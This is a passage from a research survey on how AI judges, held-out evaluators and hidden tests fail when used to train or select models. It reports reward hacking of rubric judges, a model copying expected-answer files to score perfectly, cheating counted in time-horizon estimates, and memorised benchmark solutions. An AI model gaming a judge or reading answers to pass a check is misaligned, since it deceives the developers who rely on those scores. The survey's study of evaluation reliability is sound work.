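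Results on HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, support this. The model trained against GPT-4o-mini reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained against the stronger judge kept its gains. Another AI model graded these answers, so the test used new questions and criteria but the same kind of evaluator.

Mahmoud and colleagues' panel would still have missed a serious problem if it had judged answers only with the rubrics. With the rubrics, its members preferred the medical answers of the model trained against GPT-OSS-120B to those of the untrained model on 86% of questions, but without a rubric, the same members preferred the untrained model on 78%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.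 About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content.

The panel members could recognise these faults, but their rubrics focused on other things. A held-out judge that uses the same rubric as the training judge therefore shares the rubric's blind spots, even if a different company built it. The instructions for the second comparison weren't neutral either, because judges had to count false claims and rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That is reasonable for medical advice, but it may have strengthened the preference for the untrained model's shorter answers.

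### Errors that the stronger judges may share

Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates of wrongly credited criteria lower bounds because they counted only the panel's unanimous rejections. This is true only if the unanimous verdicts are right. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, the unanimous verdict scored about 80 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to passes and fails. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of the two training judges the panel was supposed to check, scored the same.

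The panel members agreed much more closely with one another. Each matched the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. We would expect this pattern if the three models share some errors, although the two measures differ and come from different answers, and the experts may have been inconsistent. Kohli's panel included earlier models from the same three companies, and the correlations between their errors were 0.60, 0.59 and 0.52. By the formula above, three judges with the average of those correlations are equivalent to 1.4 independent votes.

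The kinds of mistakes also suggest shared errors. Judges typically erred when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements, or covered the right topic without making the required claim. GPT-4o-mini made such mistakes about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the mistakes reflect general difficulties in checking an answer against a rubric rather than quirks of one model. If so, the panel members probably make some of them too, and the measure can't count cases where at least one member makes the same mistake as the training judge.

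*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divergence with a single held-out judge. GPT-4o-mini again provided the reward, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, periodically graded the same answers to questions from outside the training set. Both judges' scores for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose at first on medical questions. Claude's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

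Yang and colleagues rely on the directions of the two curves rather than the size of the gap between them, because one judge may simply be stricter. They correctly argue that a fixed bias would move a judge's whole curve up or down, and couldn't make it fall while the other judge's curve rises. But a bias that depends on the style of the answers could cause this. If Claude marks long, formulaic answers too harshly, its score will fall as training makes such answers more common, even if their content stays equally good.

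The answers themselves suggest that the decline was real. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran into the length limit. Most human readers would notice that something was wrong. The held-out judge therefore caught errors that GPT-4o-mini missed but many other evaluators would easily notice. We can't tell from this experiment how well the held-out judge would detect errors that strong judges also find hard to spot.

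The researchers' remedy is rubric dropout, which leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. Leaving out about half the criteria raised Claude's late-training score by 2 points on medical questions and 7 on science questions. The decline on science questions shrank from about 22 points to 16. But the same judge still decides whether an answer meets the remaining criteria, so dropout doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. On medical questions, the average late-training gap between the two judges fell only from 40 to 38 points.

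The two rubric studies aren't fully independent. Both come from Scale AI and share an author, and both used GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and drew training questions from the same collection. They also trained nearly every configuration only once.

Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when the system under test is as capable as the held-out judge, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the amount of ground truth needed by more than half.

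### When held-out verdicts steer development

A developer who acts on a held-out judge's verdicts also selects for that judge's errors. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model that are all equally good, and the held-out judge's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the version with the highest score will look about 3.7 points better than it is. This is best-of-20 selection applied to models instead of answers, and it happens even if the judge never supplied a training reward.

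Wahi's single-author preprint *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes how information about a held-out test reaches a system. The most direct route is training on the test questions. Developers can also use test scores to choose which saved version of a model to keep, or to adjust how a best-of-n system ranks its candidates. An automatic process that revises a model's written instructions can copy test cases, expected answers or a judge's detailed comments into them almost word for word. Even a single overall score carries information if it is repeatedly used to choose which revision to keep or when to stop training.

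Wahi's example from a working product shows how misleading a judge's approval can be. One revision of a model's instructions raised the share of its explanations that the judge approved from 23% to 80% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The model's weights and its precision in identifying defects did not change.

New questions and new evaluators protect against different problems. If a developer chose a version because it happened to do well on certain questions, testing it on new ones will expose this even with the same judge. New questions won't expose a version that wins through a style the judge overrates, because the style works on them too. A second judge may catch the style, but if it grades the old questions, it can miss that the version was chosen because it happened to do well on them. Wahi recommends a final set of questions that nobody used during development, and asks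 researchers to state which kind of independence their test provides.

Yang and colleagues tried five dropout rates on the medical questions, and Claude's scores were highest at 50%. Some of the 2-point gain may come from using Claude both to pick the best of five single runs and to measure the gain. This is less of a concern for the science result, because both rates they tried there worked about equally well, with gains of 6 and 7 points. But Claude graded those answers too, so if rubric dropout produces a style that Claude overrates, the science questions would not reveal it.

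A developer can save a held-out panel for the final check by using another signal for routine decisions. Mahmoud and colleagues propose one that needs no judge. They have the model write answers when given the rubric, then measure how much less probability the same model assigns to those answers without the rubric. A small difference means that the model now answers much as it would if given the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it, so a developer could use the measure to decide when to stop training. However, it compares the model only with answers written to satisfy the rubric, so it can't detect errors that the rubric leaves out.

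## Hidden tests and answers committed in advance

A held-out judge may make the same mistakes as the judge it is checking. A developer can check programs more directly by running them on inputs with known correct outputs. Gozel used such hidden tests to see which errors survive when an AI judge helps choose among programs. On one task, nearly all the programs were wrong, and the judge cited the winning program's faulty line as a strength.

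### A bug the judge praised

Gozel's single-author preprint covers four small Python tasks. In each of twelve rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs, and the two with the highest scores became starting points for the next round. Half of a program's score was the share of visible tests it passed, and the other half came from an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which read the code. Gozel ran the judge through DeepEval, a widely used evaluation framework, set up as its documentation recommends. Gozel also ran hidden tests on every program but never used the results to select programs.

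One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch, so that 1–2 and 2–3 become 1–3. Gozel ran the search twice. In one run 90 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests, and in the other 93 did. The winning program merged an interval into the previous one under this condition:

`current_start <= last_end + 1`

The "+ 1" is the bug. It makes the program merge 1–2 and 3–4 into 1–4, although there is a gap between 2 and 3. (The condition would be right for whole days, since no day lies between the 2nd and the 3rd of a month, which may be why the mistake is tempting.)

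The judge gave this program a perfect score. It quoted the condition, noted that it merges 1–2 and 3–4, and concluded that the program "correctly handles touching intervals". It described the code correctly but was wrong about what the task required.

The visible tests couldn't reveal the bug, because their only example of touching intervals was 1–2 and 2–3, which the faulty condition also merges correctly. Every program passed every visible test, so only the judge's half of the score determined which ones survived.

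When Gozel had Opus solve the task itself, it succeeded in one of three attempts, and its programs contained variants of the same misunderstanding. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, succeeded in all three. With Haiku as the judge, only 4 of 96 programs scored well but failed the hidden tests, and the search ended with correct programs. Sonnet wrote the programs in both searches, so it could write correct ones, and the choice of judge affected whether the search kept them. However, Gozel ran the search with Haiku only once.

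Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a similar misjudgment from a system in commercial use. A software library caught every error and silently discarded it, hiding failures from its users. An AI judge praised this as defensive and gave the library 4 out of 5.

Gozel's search didn't always end with an incorrect program. In two runs on a task about parsing durations, 37 and 41 of the 96 programs scored well but failed the hidden tests, yet both runs ended with correct programs. On the other two tasks, Sonnet wrote correct code from the start.

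### Making the judge answer first

In *commit-first judging*, the judge writes down its own answer before it uses the candidate's, and accepts the candidate only if the two match. Zhou tried this on the wrong answers that his models had learned to write by training on their own verdicts. The judge accepted 1.2% of them, compared with 72% when he told it only to recompute each answer.

The judge could see the candidate in both cases. Hiding it until the judge had answered worked about as well, with a false positive rate of 1.0% to 1.2% on the full test set, and the judge still accepted 97% of the right answers. Zhou concludes that the commitment matters, not whether the judge can see the candidate. However, the comparison both made the judge answer first and replaced the score it had been free to choose with an exact match, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

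The acceptance rule puts a limit on the false positive rate. Let $g$ be the correct answer, $x$ the candidate's answer and $s$ the judge's own. If $x$ is wrong, the judge accepts it only when $s=x$, and then $s$ is wrong too. Therefore

$$P(s=x\mid x\neq g)\le P(s\neq g\mid x\neq g).$$

The left side is the false positive rate, and the right side is one minus the judge's solving accuracy on the problems the candidate got wrong. Zhou's judge solved about 93% of the problems, which gives a limit of about 7%. The measured rate was lower because two wrong answers to the same problem often differ.

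Given this limit, the judge that was told to recompute would have accepted at most about 7% of the wrong answers, not 72%, if it had really solved each problem and compared the results. Zhou infers that seeing the candidate swayed the judge's calculation, though the judge may also have skipped the calculation.

Using the judge's overall accuracy to set the limit assumes its errors are independent of the system's. Suppose a system gets 10 of 100 problems wrong and the judge gets 7 wrong. If their failures are unrelated, the judge solves about 93% of the ten problems the system missed, and the limit is 7%. If all seven of the judge's failures are among those ten, it solves 30% of them, and the limit rises to 70%. If it also gives the same wrong answers as the system on those seven, it will accept seven of the system's ten wrong answers. Since AI judges share many errors, a developer can't assume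 the lower figure applies.

Zhou's set-up kept this overlap small because the judge could work through each problem, while the system had to answer before doing so. A judge would have a much smaller advantage over a system that had already reasoned as well as it could.

Zhou also used the judge's independent answers as the training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, including those written after training. The reward therefore prevented the model from learning to write convincing errors, but it taught the model little mathematics, since accuracy barely changed.

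Programs are harder to match than numbers, because two correct programs can look nothing alike. In Zhou's best-of-16 experiment, having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap between acceptance and accuracy from 38 points to 23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 points to 64.

### When the judge commits to a wrong answer

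Gozel repeated the programming searches with commit-first judging, in which the judge wrote one program for each task before scoring began and then compared every candidate with it. The table shows how many of the 96 programs in each run scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

| Task and judge | Ordinary judging | Commit-first judging | Judge's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval merging, Opus | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 | Correct |
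| Interval merging, Haiku | 4 | 0 | Correct |
| Duration parsing, Opus | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 | Wrong |

(Gozel started recording the judge's own program only after the earliest runs, so the last column doesn't cover every run.)

On duration parsing, Opus's program accepted malformed input that it should have rejected. The candidates that matched it were therefore the ones with the same flaw. One run nearly recovered, with its final programs passing 96% of the hidden tests on average. In the other, the final programs passed 67%, while their average score from the judge and the visible tests was 0.99.

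The judge's own program also scored 67%, which Gozel takes as a sign that the search had converged on the judge's mistake. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the task had only three hidden tests and any program that failed just one would score 67%. The larger number of high-scoring wrong programs in both runs is better evidence that committing first did harm.

The success on interval merging may also have been partly luck. Opus solved that task in only one of the three attempts that Gozel tested separately, yet each commit-first run depended on a single attempt. If Opus had committed to a program with its usual bug, the search would probably have favoured candidates with that bug.

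Gozel suggests having the judge solve some tasks and running its answers against hidden tests before relying on it. Three attempts at each of the four tasks cost about 15 pence with Opus and 3 pence with Haiku. But Gozel's results indicate that solving ability varies from task to task and that the more expensive model isn't always better. A developer with good hidden tests for a task hardly needs the judge for it, and a judge that passes those tests may still fail on tasks without them.

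Few developers seem to use commit-first judging at all. Gozel examined the default judge configurations of eight widely used evaluation frameworks and found 24 for which the method would make sense, but none of them used it. Nine instruct the judge to work through the problem with the candidate already in view, which is the approach that failed in Zhou's experiment. All nine descend from one prompt, as a copied typing error reveals. (Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.)

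### Errors in the ground truth

Hidden tests can accept faulty programs or reject correct ones, and Gozel checked for both problems. The tests caught 15 of 16 deliberately broken programs. The other program rearranged the caller's list as a side effect, and it passed because the test meant to catch this used a list that was already in order.

Two of the 13 hidden tests also required something that the task descriptions didn't specify. Removing them didn't change the number of high-scoring wrong programs in any run. It lowered the share of hidden tests that the interval programs passed from about two thirds to about half, because every program had passed the unjustified test for that task. A hidden test is useful only if some wrong program passes all the visible tests but fails the hidden one. By that standard, 12 of Gozel's 13 were useful.

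Researchers encountered the problem of incomplete tests long before language models wrote code. *Automated program repair* tools make many small changes to a faulty program and keep a version that passes all the tests they are given. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) evaluated two such tools on 998 faulty programs that students had written for a beginners' course. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the task description, and a tool generated most of the other from a reference solution. The researchers gave one set to the repair tools and used the other to check the results.

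The repaired programs often failed the held-out tests. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break its behaviour on those held-out tests as to improve it. Tests that exercised more of the code led to better repairs. Combining several repairs of the same bug helped only slightly, similar to the small gains from panels of judges.

The students had the same difficulty when they fixed their own programs. They could submit as often as they liked, and after each attempt they learned how many of the instructor's hidden tests they had passed. They still produced programs that passed those tests and failed others. Keeping tests secret is therefore not enough to prevent this if their results guide the work.

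*Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites worse figures from earlier studies. In one study, 73% to 81% of the repairs passed the given tests without properly fixing the bug. In another, which covered three repair techniques, the share was 92% to 98%.

One possible remedy is to generate more tests automatically, which *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reports trying on 224 bugs in real Java programs. The additional tests could change which repair a tool produced, but they weren't effective at turning wrong repairs into right ones. One likely obstacle is that every test needs a correct expected output, and a tool that starts from a faulty program has no reliable source for it.

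Tests that reject correct programs distort results in the other direction. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped relying on a set of real software problems in which a model's solution must pass the project's tests. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the set, choosing problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject working solutions.

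That amounts to at least 16% of the whole set. Tests that reject correct solutions were probably more common among the audited problems than among the rest, because such tests make models fail. Selecting problems that models failed therefore yields a higher share of wrongly rejected solutions, just as selecting accepted outputs yields a higher share of wrongly accepted ones. The best models had reached 80.9% by then. If the tests for that 16% rejected every correct solution, a model without inside knowledge could have reached 84% at most.

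Some models may have already seen the solutions to the problems they were tested on. According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), a short news summary, 35.5% of the audited problems required particular function names that the task description didn't give. The audit also found models reproducing the original fixes exactly, a sign that they had seen them in training. Because a model can remember an arbitrary function name but can hardly guess one, selecting models by such tests would favour those that had memorised the solutions.

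OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that the audit covered the 731 public tasks and that overly strict tests were one of the four kinds of fault.

Labels written by people can also be wrong. Wahi describes a system that repeatedly rewrote an AI model's instructions for reviewing contracts and kept the versions that agreed best with human decisions. A bug in the software that imported those decisions had marked some faulty contracts as acceptable. The model correctly reported that one contract lacked required tax clauses, but this counted as a mistake because it contradicted the wrong label, so the system deleted the tax rules from the instructions.

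A system can also pass a check by circumventing it. In another of Wahi's tests, a model found files containing the expected answers and copied them, scoring perfectly on 47 cases. Without access to the files, it scored 68%. Wahi noticed because the expected answer to one case wrongly treated a full stop in a standard introduction as a serious violation, which no honest reviewer would have done. Wahi now includes impossible cases on purpose, so that a perfect score reveals that a model has seen the answers. This method can't detect answers that are wrong but convincing.

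A developer who detects cheating must still decide how to count it. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*: the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ranging from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. Counting cheating as failure may make the estimate too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success partly measures how well the model exploits the tests. METR didn't consider the figures robust.

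### Where no exact check exists

A summary or a piece of advice has no test suite, and many versions can be right. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) studied how to help a judge in such cases. They kept each judge's model and instructions the same and varied the material it received.

In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information to estimate the cost. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three separate attempts. When it also received the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

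Kumar and colleagues measured judges' *balanced accuracy* on 1,100 human-labelled claims. This is the average of the share of errors a judge flags and the share of correct items it does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, so for these errors, providing the source improved accuracy far more than using a more expensive model. Source documents would not have helped with the interval task, where the judge had all the information it needed but misunderstood the requirement.

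The judge doesn't need the whole source. In a test on 166 answers, it found 93% of the errors with the full source and 91% with only the three sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. With the shorter excerpts, it flagged slightly more correct text. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for every complaint reduced false alarms from 3.4 to 2.9 per correct answer, and the judge still found almost as many errors.

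Giving the judge a reference answer is riskier. On news summaries, a judge with the original article reached a balanced accuracy of 0.769. Adding a correct, human-written summary reduced this to 0.618, because the judge flagged 70% of the correct sentences, up from 31%. A good summary can include facts that another good summary omits, and the judge apparently treated these as errors. On questions with a single right answer, the correct answer helped more than the source did.

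This suggests that commit-first judging is poorly suited to open-ended tasks, since a judge that compares a summary with its own would have the same problem. Kumar and colleagues didn't test this directly, but two of their results also suggest it. Asking a judge to restate the source before judging a summary lowered its accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665. In another test, a judge without the source flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer and 54% when it also saw the question. The question may have led it to form its own answer and reject any that differed, although the wording of the instructions changed too.

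An evaluator that works differently may be more useful than a second judge of the same kind. Kumar and colleagues built one from a small model that only estimates whether one statement follows from another. On answers based on retrieved text, it found about as many errors as an AI judge that was given the source, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But on summaries that paraphrased their source, it flagged almost everything. The comparison would be more informative if it also showed whether the two evaluators miss the same errors.

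Developers often return a judge's complaints to the system so it can revise its work. Kumar and colleagues tested this on three tasks whose results a program could score. The table gives the percentage correct after one revision. In the last row, the complaints came from the scoring program.

| Feedback to the system | Following instructions | Factual questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
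| Before any revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the relevant material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the relevant material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| "Revise", with no complaints | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Errors found by the program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The judge without the relevant material did the most damage on instruction following, where it hadn't seen the instructions. In response to the judge's complaints, the system fixed 90 unmet requirements but violated 331 that it had already met. In a smaller test with repeated revisions, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 68% after three rounds. Hiding only the format and content requirements, while showing the judge the rest of the user's request, still lowered the result by 8 points.

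Access to the material didn't guarantee an improvement either. On school mathematics, only about a fifth of the informed judge's complaints were right, and the system ended slightly worse than it began. A different judge with the same access improved results on all three tasks. A judge can find most of the errors and still do harm if it also reports many that don't exist, so a developer should have experts check a sample of its complaints and count how many are justified before letting a system act on them.

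Of the 81 predictions that Kumar and colleagues recorded and then tested, only 32 met the thresholds they had set, so their practical findings are better supported than the theory behind them. They didn't train a system to satisfy the informed judge or use that judge to pick the best of many outputs. The judge's accuracy on ordinary outputs may not hold for outputs produced or chosen in those ways, so experts would need to check a fresh sample of the ones it accepts, with the source in hand.
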